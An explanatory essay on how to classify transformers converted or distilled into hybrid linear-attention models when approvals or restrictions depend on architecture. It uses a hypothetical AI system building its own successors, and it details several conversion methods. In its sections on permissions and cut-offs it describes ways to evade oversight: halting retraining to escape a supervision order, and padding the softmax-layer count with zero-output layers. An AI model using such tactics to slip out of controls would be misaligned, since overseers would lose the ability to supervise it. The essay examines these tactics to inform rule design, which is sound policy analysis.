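# Classifying converted and distilled AI models: by lineage or by structure

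## Why the status of a converted model matters

Most leading AI models are transformers, a type of neural network that a team at Google introduced in 2017. Engineers can now turn a trained transformer into a different type of model by replacing some of its internal parts and retraining it briefly. The converted model keeps most of what the original learned but only part of its design. Engineers don't need to decide whether it is still a transformer, but the classification matters when a law, licence or company policy treats AI models differently by type, because an approval or ban that applied to the original may not apply to the converted model.

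Suppose that an AI system may build successors (models that will replace or follow it), but only with a vetted architecture, meaning one that some authority has examined and approved. So far the authority has approved only the transformer. The system takes a vetted transformer with 8 billion parameters and 36 layers. In 27 of those layers, it replaces standard attention with linear attention, which needs less computation, and then briefly retrains the model. Does the approval cover the result?

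The approval scheme is invented, but *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (Chen, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same conversion of Qwen3-8B, an open transformer from Alibaba. The conversion required 2.3 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), less than 0.01% of the amount used in the original training. The training stages for a smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter model in the same family took about 91 GPU-hours. It is also plausible that an AI system would do the building. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets out the company's aim of making an automated AI researcher, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that the company's agents already produce more than three days of research output per human day. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis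 and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which larger training runs could use only listed techniques, including listed architectures.

### Weights, training and distillation

A neural network turns an input into an output through many multiplications and additions. The *architecture* determines which operations happen and in what order. The *weights*, also called parameters, are the numbers used in those operations; NTIA, a US government agency, defines them as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output. Two models with identical architectures can behave very differently because their weights differ. For example, a transformer produces gibberish before training, when its weights are still random.

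The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training, which adjusts a model's weights, into two main stages. In *pre-training*, a model processes billions or trillions of examples and acquires a broad base of information. A language model does this mostly by predicting the next token. Pre-training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In *fine-tuning*, which is much cheaper, developers then train the base model further on selected data, for instance to make it better at reading radiological images or to reward the kinds of answers people prefer.

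*Distillation* means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the simplest version, the student learns from the teacher's outputs. Sometimes it also learns to reproduce the teacher's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the teacher computes while producing an answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have transferred strong abilities using as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. The student need not copy any of the teacher's weights or share its architecture.

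In the running case, the converted model has both kinds of tie to its parent. The AI system copies most of the parent's weights into the new model, then uses the unmodified parent as a teacher during retraining.

### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer has two working parts. The *token mixer* moves information between positions in the text. The *feed-forward block* then processes each position separately, without looking at any of the others. If $X$ stands for a list of vectors, one for each token, a layer computes

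$$H = \mathrm{Mixer}(X) + X, \qquad X' = \mathrm{FeedForward}(H) + H$$

and passes $X'$ to the next layer. (Each part adds its result to what it received, so a layer amends the representation of the text and does not write it afresh. The formula omits some rescaling steps.) When a model connects "she" to a name three paragraphs earlier, the connection has to pass through a token mixer, because nothing else in the network lets one position affect another.

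In a standard transformer the token mixer is *softmax attention*, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, made the basis of the whole design. For every token the layer computes three vectors by multiplying the token's current representation by learned matrices: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The query stands for what the token is looking for, the key for what it offers to other tokens' searches, and the value for the content it hands over. These glosses are only an aid to memory, since training decides what the vectors really encode. The output at position $t$ is

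$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}\, v_i$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. In words: compare the current token's query with the key of every token so far, itself included, to get a score for each; turn the scores into positive shares that add up to one; and take the average of the values in those shares. The function that turns scores into shares is the softmax. If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, their shares are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the best match dominates without silencing the others. The division by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores small. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the softmax into a region where training barely makes progress.

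Because this formula sums over all earlier tokens, reading a text of $n$ tokens takes on the order of $n^2$ comparisons, so doubling the text quadruples the work. Attention takes less computation than the older recurrent networks as long as the text has fewer tokens than each token's vector has entries. Vaswani and colleagues noted in 2017 that this was usually true of the sentences that translation systems handled, but many current uses of language models exceed that length. *Speed Always Wins* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists whole documents, agents that call one tool after another, and extended chains of reasoning as sources of long inputs. Qwen3-8B has vectors of 4,096 entries and accepts about 131,000 tokens, 32 times as many.

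Attention also takes a lot of memory. To compute the next token, the model needs the keys and values of all the previous ones, which it stores in the KV cache. According to the figures in *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), the cache of Qwen3-8B holds 73,728 numbers for each token. At two bytes a number, a text of full length fills about 19 gigabytes, more than the model's weights (about 16). Linear attention drops the softmax so that the model can sum the past into a memory of fixed size. If only 9 of the 36 layers keep a cache, it shrinks to about 5 gigabytes, and the fixed memories of the other 27 layers add only some tens of megabytes. In tests by Chen and colleagues on their 1.7-billion-parameter model, the converted version generated text up to three times as fast as the original at 512,000 tokens, and the original ran out of GPU memory at a million.

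There is an ordinary engineering reason to convert a transformer, so a system that builds its successors this way isn't necessarily trying to get around anything.

The conversion replaces three quarters of the attention mixers in Qwen3-8B, but these hold only about 14% of the model's weights. Based on the dimensions in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) and those that Chen and colleagues list, each attention mixer has about 42 million weights and each feed-forward block about 151 million, so the 27 replaced mixers hold some 1.1 billion of the model's 8.2 billion weights. Even these are not entirely discarded, since Chen and colleagues use the old attention matrices as starting values for the new layers. However, the conversion also adds enough new parts to make the model roughly 10% larger, and retraining can change all the other weights. Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention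 Linearization*, update all the weights once the new layers have settled. Counting weights makes the converted model look like a lightly edited copy of its parent, but it looks like a different machine to someone who examines how information moves through the text.

### Three rules

An authority could settle the case by any of three rules. A *lineage rule* bases a model's status on the models it descends from. A *structure rule* bases it on the final architecture, whatever the model's history. A *behaviour rule* bases it on how far the model's measured behaviour differs from that of an earlier model.

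Under a lineage rule, the approval covers the converted model because a vetted transformer supplied its weights and served as its teacher during distillation. Under a structure rule, the result depends on how "transformer" is defined. If every layer must use softmax attention, the converted model fails because 27 of its layers don't. It passes if only some layers need to use it. A structure rule would also cover a transformer that an unknown party trained from scratch on unknown data, which a lineage rule would exclude.

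Under a behaviour rule, a converted model's status depends on its test results, which depend heavily on how well it was converted. Raje and colleagues converted two transformers of 4 and 7 billion parameters, replacing the same proportion of layers as in the running case (27 of 36). Their models recovered 87–94% of the originals' performance on common-sense questions, 83–93% on mathematical reasoning, and all of it on retrieval, which means finding a planted fact in a long text. The best of six earlier methods they compared had preserved only 68% of its original's retrieval accuracy and about two thirds of its reasoning score. Models with very similar ancestry and layout can therefore perform very differently, and neither a lineage rule nor a structure rule would reflect the difference.

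These tests measure ability, but an authority that vets models presumably also cares about conduct. Chen and colleagues warn that their conversion may weaken the instruction-following and alignment behaviours that the original model acquired after pre-training, because they retrain on ordinary web text. They describe this as a common shortcoming of existing methods for making hybrids, which mix softmax attention with layers that need less computation. A converted model could match the original on every mathematics problem and still be more likely to help with a dangerous request.

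The status of a converted model depends largely on why the authority approved the original transformer. One possible reason is its architecture. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body for AI safety, advises developers to prefer, all else equal, architectures that cannot reason at length without writing the steps down where people can read them. It counts standard transformers among these. If the authority approved the transformer for this reason, a converted model would need to have the same property, and descent from an approved transformer would not be enough.

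If the approval instead rests on tests of one particular model, even small changes are a problem. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts AI with aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification, and argues that fine-tuning and retraining invalidate evidence gathered at a fixed moment. If fine-tuning has that effect, replacing 27 token mixers surely does. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) concludes that, for systems that help develop their successors, evaluators should assess updates and whole lineages as well as single models.

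People who work on AI safety already disagree about which kind of rule to write. The online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* is about a possible commitment by laboratories to avoid models that reason in internal activations rather than in readable text. One proposal ties the commitment to measured monitorability, which makes it a behaviour rule. A participant objects that measuring monitorability without considering the architecture will overestimate safety, and suggests basing the commitment on both.

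### Permission and restriction

In the running case, the status is a permission. The builder wants the converted model to keep it, and a strict rule would take it away. But a status can also be a restriction. For example, the authority might discover that the original 8-billion-parameter model gives usable advice on making weapons, and order that nobody run it without human supervision. The builder would then want the converted model to lose its parent's status, and a strict rule would apply the restriction to the converted model too.

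The lineage rule changes sides between the two uses. It was generous with the approval, which passed to the converted model by descent. It is severe with the supervision order, which passes down in the same way, and no amount of rebuilding will shake it off. A structure rule that demands softmax attention in every layer does the reverse. It withholds the approval, and then, if the order applies to models with the original's architecture, it lets the converted model escape supervision, although the weapons advice may well have survived in weights that the conversion hardly touched. (A looser definition of the transformer would undo both results together.)

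Under a behaviour rule, the outcome depends on the quality of the conversion. A faithful copy keeps the approval and remains subject to the order. A poor copy loses the approval, which seems right, but it also escapes the order, which seems less so. A builder who dislikes the order therefore has a reason to stop retraining while the model is still visibly damaged, obtain a ruling that it is a new model, and restore the missing abilities afterwards. Raje and colleagues needed only about 3 billion tokens for their entire recovery. To prevent this, the authority would have to test the model again after every further round of training.

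An authority need not use the same rule for approvals and restrictions. A cautious one might apply a strict structure rule to approvals and a lineage rule to restrictions, so that the converted model would lose its parent's approval but remain under the supervision order. A builder would prefer the reverse. The cautious approach would burden people who convert a model only to fit a long document into memory, because they would need a fresh approval for a model that may behave almost exactly as its parent did.

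## Structure: what makes a model a transformer

Classifying models by structure requires a definition of "transformer". The token mixer is the obvious basis for one, because a converted model has the same kind of feed-forward blocks as its parent. But token mixers with different names can be hard to tell apart, since one change to the attention formula gives the same update that state-space models use.

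### Attention as a running total

Softmax attention scores the match between a query and a key with an exponential, but other scores work too. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, wrote attention for any similarity function,

$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{i \le t} \mathrm{sim}(q_t, k_i)\, v_i}{\sum_{i \le t} \mathrm{sim}(q_t, k_i)}$$

and required only that the similarity never be negative. Setting it to $\exp(q \cdot k/\sqrt{d})$ gives softmax attention. They chose a similarity that splits into a query part and a key part, $\phi(q) \cdot \phi(k)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed function of one vector. (Theirs adds one to positive entries and exponentiates negative ones, which keeps every score above zero.)

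After the split, $\phi(q_t)$ is the same in every term of the sum, so it can move outside. What stays inside involves only keys and values, and the model can add it up as it reads. Now write $q$ and $k$ for the transformed vectors and leave out the denominator, which is a second running total that some later designs replace with a rescaling step. The result is linear attention in its recurrent form:

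$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t, \qquad y_t = q_t S_t$$

Here $k_t v_t$ is the grid formed by multiplying every entry of the key by every entry of the value. The grid $S_t$ is the *state*, and its size depends on the length of the vectors, not the length of the text.

The exponential also splits, but into infinitely many parts. Since $\exp(qk) = 1 + qk + (qk)^2/2 + \dots$, a model with one-number keys would need a running total of $v$, another of $kv$, another of $k^2v$, and so on. *2Mamba2Furious* (Mongaras and Larson, 2026) treats linear attention as the version that keeps only the first power. Each higher power needs a much larger state, so in practice softmax attention stores the keys and values themselves. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes softmax attention as a state-space model whose state grows with the text.

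A plain running total never forgets anything, which is a problem in a long text. Many later designs therefore shrink the old state at each step by a factor $a_t$ between 0 and 1, called a decay or a gate:

$$S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t$$

For example, both versions can be applied to a text of three tokens in which the keys are 1, 2 and 1, the values are 3, 1 and 2, and the last token's query is 2.

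| Token | Key | Value | Query × key × value | State, no decay | Same product, after decay of 0.5 | State, decay of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 3.75 |
| Output | | | 6 + 4 + 4 = 14 | 2 × 7 = 14 | 1.5 + 2 + 4 = 7.5 | 2 × 3.75 = 7.5 |

The product columns show the calculation done as in attention, by comparing the query with every earlier key and adding up the results. The state columns show it done with a running total, without going back to earlier tokens. Both methods give 14 without decay and 7.5 with it. On the same numbers, softmax attention gives about 1.32, and linear attention with its denominator restored gives 14/8, or 1.75. So dropping the softmax changes the function, but switching from a sum over positions to a running total does not.

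### One function, two programs

State-space models came out of control theory, with different letters. A layer of this kind computes

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

where $h$ is the state and $x$ the input. Call the input a value, $B$ a key and $C$ a query, and let $A_t$ be a single number, and this is linear attention with decay. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, proved the match and built the Mamba-2 architecture on it. They complain that people often confuse attention as a function with attention as an algorithm. In their terms, the sum over positions and the running total are two algorithms for one function.

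Mamba-2's software splits text into chunks. Within each layer, it uses attention to compare tokens pairwise inside each chunk and a state-space model to pass a state from one chunk to the next. A model therefore can't be classified by how its computation is written in code.

The result is narrower than the title of Dao and Gu's paper suggests. They acknowledge in a footnote that the connection holds only for certain kinds of attention, which don't include softmax attention. In *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*, Rochau (2026) worked out how far the match extends on the state-space side. Under some conditions on how a layer reads its input, the match covers every model in which, after one fixed change of coordinates, each number in the state fades without mixing with the others. This includes Mamba versions 1 to 3, but generally not DeltaNet, which erases what the state holds under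 a key before writing something new there.

The converted Qwen3-8B falls inside the overlap. It keeps softmax attention in nine of its 36 layers. For the other 27, Chen and colleagues chose Lightning Attention, whose core is the decay update above with a fixed $a$. A rule that approved "attention" and excluded "state-space models" would both approve and exclude each of those 27 layers.

An authority can't simply defer to researchers' usage either, because it is inconsistent. Katharopoulos and colleagues called their fully linear model a "linear transformer". *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) likewise puts linear attention in the attention class and state-space models in another, whereas Sun and colleagues group linear attention and state-space models together under linear sequence modelling. Researchers also disagree about hybrids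 that keep softmax attention in a quarter of their layers. Chen and colleagues call them "Hybrid Transformer architectures", but Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, list them among "non-transformer language models".

### Five structural tests

An authority would have to write its own definition. There are at least five candidates:

- *Any softmax.* A model is a transformer if at least one of its token mixers weights past values by a softmax over query-key scores.
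- *Minimum share.* A model is a transformer if at least a given fraction of its layers have such a mixer. The table below uses 25%.
- *Growing memory.* A model is a transformer if the memory it needs to produce the next token keeps growing with the text, up to the longest text it accepts.
- *Template.* A model is a transformer if its code matches an approved program in everything except sizes, such as the number of layers.
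- *Function.* A model is a transformer if an approved mixer, with suitable weights, could reproduce the output of each of its mixers on every input. The table assumes that the authority has approved only softmax attention over all earlier tokens.

The table applies them to five designs. In the sliding-window model, every layer uses softmax attention over only a fixed number of recent tokens. The model uses the standard transformer template.

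| Design | Any softmax | 25% share | Growing memory | Template | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hybrid, 7 of 28 layers softmax | Yes | Yes, exactly | Yes | No | No |
| Fully linear attention | No | No | No | No | No |
| Sliding-window transformer | Yes | Yes | No | No, unless the template has a window setting | Only on texts shorter than the window |
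| Mamba-type model | No | No | No | No | No |

The tests give consistent results for three of the designs but conflicting results for the hybrid and the sliding-window model. The hybrid's memory keeps growing, but at a quarter of the usual rate. The sliding-window model, which most engineers would readily call a transformer, stops needing more memory once its window is full. It also computes a different function from full attention on long texts. A softmax never gives any token a weight of exactly zero, so full attention can't reproduce a layer that excludes every token beyond a certain distance.

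As expected from the algebra, no test separates the fully linear model from the Mamba-type one. The function test can separate them if the authority approves a broader function. Katharopoulos and colleagues' definition allows any non-negative similarity, so their linear transformer passes under it. Mamba-2 still fails because its queries and keys can produce negative scores, even though Dao and Gu count it as a form of attention.

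The template test has a different weakness. It compares programs rather than what they compute. FlashAttention, a widely used program, computes ordinary softmax attention in small tiles to make better use of the hardware. A strict comparison of code would reject it even though this difference doesn't affect the output.

Some designs don't fit the tests' categories. Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026), in *On Subquadratic Architectures*, converted a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model so that every layer runs two mixers side by side, softmax attention over a 512-token window (plus four fixed tokens) and linear attention over the whole text, and blends them with a learned gate. The model has softmax in every layer, yet its memory doesn't grow. Mongaras and Larson build a series of layer designs that runs from Mamba-2 to softmax attention. They simplify Mamba-2, then square its query-key scores,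 then exponentiate them instead. They say the last version can be read either as an exponentiated Mamba or as softmax attention with a decay and a short convolution (a step that blends each token with its neighbour). This version needs a full cache of keys and values. The squared version does not, but its fixed state is so large that, with the 64-entry vectors they used, it takes up more memory than softmax attention until the text passes about 1,058 tokens.

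### What a cut-off does

The minimum-share test needs a cut-off, and similar models can fall on either side of it. With a cut-off of 25%, a 28-layer hybrid passes with seven softmax layers and fails with six. Chen and colleagues keep softmax attention in a quarter of the layers, rounded down. That leaves seven softmax layers in a 28-layer model, which passes, and seven in a 30-layer model, which fails at 23%. Published designs also fall on both sides. Olmo Hybrid passes with one softmax layer in four, while the hybrids that Hartl and colleagues trained from scratch fail with three in 24.

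The best evidence on whether anything changes at such a line comes from *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models with six kinds of linear layer, at ratios from 24 linear layers per softmax layer down to three, along with fully linear models and a standard transformer. Average accuracy on ordinary language tasks varied by less than one percentage point across the ratios, but recall differed more. On RULER, a set of tests of finding and combining facts in long inputs, the fully linear models with 1.3 billion parameters scored roughly 0.1 to 0.35, against about 0.42 for the transformer. Scores rose steadily with more softmax layers, and most designs came close to the transformer or passed it at a ratio of three to one.

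If an authority insists on a cut-off, 25% is therefore arguably the least bad choice, since recall levels off around there, though without a jump. However, Wang and colleagues recommend any ratio between three and six to one, and a 25% cut-off would reject all of these except three to one.

The kind of linear layer also seems to matter at least as much as the share of softmax layers. In the same study, hybrids with learned gates beat the transformer's recall by two to five points at their best ratio, while RetNet, whose decay is fixed, stayed near zero even with softmax layers added. But when Chen and colleagues trained hybrids from scratch with each of five linear mixers, Lightning Attention did best at long range, even though Wang and colleagues describe its update as the same as RetNet's. The two groups used different position encodings and other details, which may explain the conflict.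 Neither the share of softmax layers nor the type of linear layer reliably predicts a hybrid's recall. It also matters which layers keep their softmax. Among converted models that all kept it in a quarter of their layers, Chen and colleagues measured retrieval at 8,000 tokens from 42.5% to 94.9%.

A share is also easy to inflate. Each layer adds its output to its input, so a layer that outputs only zeros has no effect. A builder whose 28-layer model has six softmax layers could insert two more that output only zeros, reach eight of 30, and pass without changing the model's outputs.

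### What still separates the classes

The clearest difference is memory. Merrill and colleagues list how much one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model needs at 32,000 tokens. Full softmax attention needs 128 MiB when groups of heads (the parallel units within a layer) share keys and values. A 4,096-token sliding window needs 16 MiB, and Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that adds decay to DeltaNet, needs about 1 MiB at any length. The sliding-window layer is proportionally closer to full attention, which needs 8 times as much memory, than to Gated DeltaNet, which needs about a sixteenth as much, although the growing-memory test groups it with recurrent layers.

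A fixed memory also limits recall, and training cannot remove that limit. A state of $b$ bits can distinguish at most $2^b$ situations, but a table of $n$ yes-or-no entries can be filled in $2^n$ ways, so a model that must answer questions about any entry needs at least $n$ bits. *Overcoming Long-Context Limitations of State-Space Models via Context-Dependent Sparse Attention* (2025) proves a similar result, that the state must grow in proportion to the number of entries. It is less clear how soon the limit matters in practice. Mongaras and Larson's squared model, which has a large fixed state, did slightly better than softmax attention at finding a password hidden in a long text, and much better than Mamba-2. These were small models trained on texts of up to 8,192 tokens.

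Recall is no longer an obvious weakness of hybrids. Merrill and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens and compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer of nearly the same size trained in largely the same way. The hybrid reached the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer training tokens. On RULER, it scored lower at 4,000 tokens (92.8 against 95.8) but higher at 64,000 (76.9 against 70.9) when both models used the same method of extending them to long texts. With another method, the hybrid's score at 64,000 tokens rose to 85.0.

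Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid both have full softmax attention in only a quarter of their layers. Olmo 3 uses sliding-window attention in the rest, and Olmo Hybrid replaces those layers. The comparison is therefore less clear-cut than "hybrid beats transformer", which is how it will often be read. If the minimum-share test counted only layers with attention over the whole text, any cut-off strict enough to exclude Olmo Hybrid would also exclude Olmo 3.

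*State tracking* divides the models differently. It means following a sequence of changes whose order matters, as in the shell game, where a player must say where the ball is after the cups have been swapped. Merrill and colleagues show that transformers of fixed depth can't do this for arbitrarily long sequences, assuming a standard but unproven conjecture in complexity theory. (*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves related limits on transformers without the conjecture.) Mamba has the same limitation, because each number in its state fades by separate multiplications, and a product of numbers is the same in any order.

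Gated DeltaNet can track the cups if its updates can flip part of the state as well as shrink it. In small-scale tests, the transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of swaps grew, while the recurrent model and the hybrid stayed nearly perfect. But the recurrent model lost accuracy when it had to look up entries in a long list. Only the hybrid stayed accurate on a task that combined the two, tracking which position a variable pointed to and then reading the list there.

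Merrill and colleagues double one coefficient in the update rule to allow the flip. Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, two other hybrids built on this family of layers, don't double it. The change adds no layers and doesn't alter the state size or the softmax layers, so a hybrid gets the same result on all five tests with or without it.

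## How a transformer is converted or distilled into another architecture

An authority can apply the structural tests by examining only the finished model. To apply a lineage rule, it must also know how the builder made the model: which weights came from the parent, which started from scratch, and what the builder trained the model to imitate. Published methods differ on all three points, and some treat parts of the same model differently.

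### HALO, step by step

Chen and colleagues converted Qwen3-8B with HALO, a five-step method they published in January 2026. They adapted it from the method in *RADLADS* (Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025), which turns transformers into models with no softmax attention. Chen and colleagues wanted to make hybrids, so they also needed a way to choose which attention layers to keep.

The conversion begins by copying weights from the parent model. Besides the matrices for queries, keys and values, an attention layer has a fourth, the output projection, which turns the result back into a vector of the model's usual length. Lightning Attention, the linear mixer in the running case, uses the same four, so Chen and colleagues copy them into a new linear layer for each of the 36 attention layers. In Qwen3-8B, 32 query heads share eight sets of keys and values to save cache memory. A linear layer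 has no such cache, so every head gets its own copy. The new layers also have an output gate, which multiplies each entry of the layer's output by a number between 0 and 1. The parent has no matching part, so the gate's weights start out random.

The second step reduces the difference that dropping the softmax makes to each layer's output. Each new layer $\ell$ receives the same input $X_{\ell-1}$ as the attention layer it might replace, and training minimizes the average squared difference between its output and the original output $Y_\ell$:

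$$\text{loss}_\ell = \mathrm{mean}\left[\left(Y_\ell - \mathrm{Linear}_\ell(X_{\ell-1})\right)^2\right]$$

Only the new layers change in this step. Each one trains separately on the parent's activations, so a poorly trained layer doesn't affect the training of later layers. The step uses 320 million tokens, in passages of 512 tokens. Using up to four times as much data didn't make the final model better overall.

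Every attention layer now has a possible replacement, and the third step is to choose which quarter of the attention layers to keep. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (November 2026) treats this as picking a fixed number of layers from the whole stack. Picking nine layers out of 36 gives about 94 million possible choices, too many to test. Developers who train hybrids from scratch usually space the attention layers evenly, but *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) points out that builders can't tell from a fixed pattern which layers of a trained transformer they can safely replace.

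Chen and colleagues test the layers one at a time. They replace only layer $i$, then measure the model's recall $R_i$ (how well it extracts information from a text) and its accuracy on common-sense questions $C_i$, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The layer's score is

$$s_i = \frac{R_{\max} - R_i}{C_{\max} - C_i + \epsilon}$$

where $R_{\max}$ and $C_{\max}$ are the best results among all these one-layer replacements and $\epsilon$ is 0.000001, which prevents division by zero. A high score means that replacing the layer costs a lot of recall but little common sense. Suppose that replacing one layer leaves recall 0.30 below the best result and common sense 0.02 below. Its score is about 15. If the shortfalls for another layer are 0.10 and 0.05, its score is about 2. The first layer is the better one to keep, because linear attention is weakest at recall.

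Under this formula, the layer whose replacement hurts common sense least will almost certainly stay, even if it hardly matters for recall. Its denominator is just $\epsilon$, so a recall shortfall of only 0.001 gives it a score of 1,000.

Which layers keep softmax attention also depends heavily on the scoring method. In the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B, HALO keeps layers 2, 3, 6, 8, 9, 21 and 25, counting from zero. An earlier method called KL-LS, which scores layers by how closely the model's predictions still match the parent's, would select only two of the same layers, 21 and 25. Two hybrids with the same parent and the same share of softmax attention could therefore have it in mostly different layers.

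In the fourth step, Chen and colleagues assemble the hybrid and train it as a whole. Even the attention layers they keep change at this point. They gain output gates and lose their position encoding, the mechanism that Qwen3 uses to mark the order of tokens (the linear layers have it instead). The original Qwen3 model, which stays frozen, acts as the teacher. Both models read the same text, and at each position both give a probability for every possible next token. Training reduces the *KL divergence* between the two sets of probabilities,

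$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the teacher's probability for token $x$ and $q(x)$ is the student's. The divergence is zero when the two agree exactly and positive otherwise. For example, if only two tokens are possible and the teacher gives them 90% and 10% while the student gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is $0.9 \ln 1.5 + 0.1 \ln 0.25$, or about 0.23. In ordinary pre-training a model learns only which token actually came next. Here it also learns how plausible the teacher finds all the others. This step takes a billion tokens, again in passages of 512.

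The last step is fine-tuning on another billion tokens of longer text, in passages of about 16,000 tokens, with a lower learning rate so that each update changes the weights less.

### What conversion costs

HALO's three training steps use 2.3 billion tokens in total. Chen and colleagues compare this with five earlier methods for making hybrids: SMART used more than 7 billion tokens, *The Mamba in the Llama* (2024) and RAD used 20 billion each, KL-LS used 25 billion, and Jet-Nemotron used 400 billion. Much of the difference can come from choosing the layers. KL-LS runs a separate 700-million-token distillation for each layer, so a 36-layer model uses about 25 billion tokens on the search alone. HALO tests layers one at a time without training, which requires processing only 234 million tokens.

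The comparison covers only methods that produce this kind of hybrid, and several other methods are cheaper than HALO. Goldstein and colleagues needed only 350 to 700 million tokens to convert Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters into fully recurrent ones. The largest conversion cost less than $2,000.

More training tokens don't necessarily give a better result. In *What Matters in Linearizing Language Models?*, Haller, Golde and Akbik (2025) used one recipe to convert the same transformers with seven different mixers. They copied all the parent's parameters, started any new ones from scratch, and trained on 3 billion tokens. At 1.7 billion parameters, the converted models kept between 71% and 94% of the parent's average score, depending on the mixer. Extending training to 10 billion tokens did not close the gaps.

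### How much of the parent survives

"Keeping" a parent's weight can mean just copying it into the new model, or also leaving it unchanged during training. HALO copies nearly all of the weights but then trains the whole model. The methods below range from those that leave almost all of the parent's weights unchanged to one that copies none.

A model can lose abilities in conversion even when its weights are preserved. Raje and colleagues converted Qwen3-4B without distillation by limiting three quarters of its attention layers to a 256-token window plus four fixed tokens. Its score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 96% to 17%.

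*Liger* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reuses all the parent's weights and adds no new parts that need training. Its linear layers need a gate to control forgetting, which would normally have its own weights. *Liger* instead computes the gate by averaging groups of entries in the key vector, so the key matrix produces both the keys and the gate. It then makes *low-rank updates* to the query, key and value matrices and leaves everything else frozen. A low-rank update changes a large matrix by adding the product of two thin ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 update has about 66,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Liger* trains 0.085% as many parameters as the model contains, on about 20 million tokens. The model is trained without a teacher to predict the next token in a set of instructions and answers, so its only link to the parent is through the weights.

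Each Liger layer also keeps softmax attention over the last 64 tokens and averages its output with the linear mixer's. Like Hartl and colleagues' two-mixer design, the model therefore has softmax attention in every layer, even though its memory stops growing.

Low-rank conversion goes back to *LoLCATs* (October 2024), in which Zhang, Arora and colleagues froze every original weight and inserted small new layers after the query and key matrices. These layers learn the function $\phi$ that linear attention applies to queries and keys, a function Katharopoulos and colleagues had fixed in advance. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the new layers have 16.8 million weights, or 0.2% of the total. Zhang and colleagues first trained them to reproduce the output of softmax attention. They then removed softmax attention except within a sliding window, and repaired the remaining errors with low-rank updates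 trained on next-token prediction.

The whole process took 40 million tokens, and they applied it to a 405-billion-parameter model in about 450 GPU-hours. They trained that model's 126 attention layers in smaller blocks because training them all together had failed.

Two methods from August 2024 replace more of each mixer but can leave the feed-forward blocks frozen. *The Mamba in the Llama* uses the match between attention and state-space models to copy the query, key and value matrices into the corresponding parts of a Mamba layer. The remaining Mamba weights are new. Mamba layers replace half the attention layers first, then more after a round of distillation, until one in four is left.

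The other method is MOHAWK. *Transformers to SSMs* (Bick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used it to turn Phi-1.5, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, into a variant of Mamba-2. A mixer's effect on a text can be written as a grid of numbers, each showing how much one token takes from another. Bick and colleagues first train the new mixer so that its grid resembles the attention grid, then train it to match the attention layer's output. These two stages use only 240 million tokens. In the third stage, they copy the teacher's embeddings (the vectors that represent each token), feed-forward blocks and output layer into the student, and train the complete student on the teacher's predictions for another 2.76 billion tokens. Mamba-2 also has a convolution and a gate that attention lacks, and they set both to have no effect at first. A hybrid version that kept four of the 24 attention layers took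 5 billion tokens. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) uses the same three stages.

To check the method, Bick and colleagues also "converted" Phi-1.5 into itself. They copied all its weights except those of the attention layers, which they restarted from scratch, and then ran the three stages. The result had the same average score as the original. It would also pass the same structural tests, even though its attention layers were trained to imitate the original's rather than copied from them.

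Later methods usually retrain the whole model. RADLADS, published in May 2025, leaves no softmax attention in the model. According to Raje and colleagues, these methods usually copy the attention matrices into the new layers, match the original layers' outputs, and then train the whole student on the teacher's predictions over a fixed collection of text.

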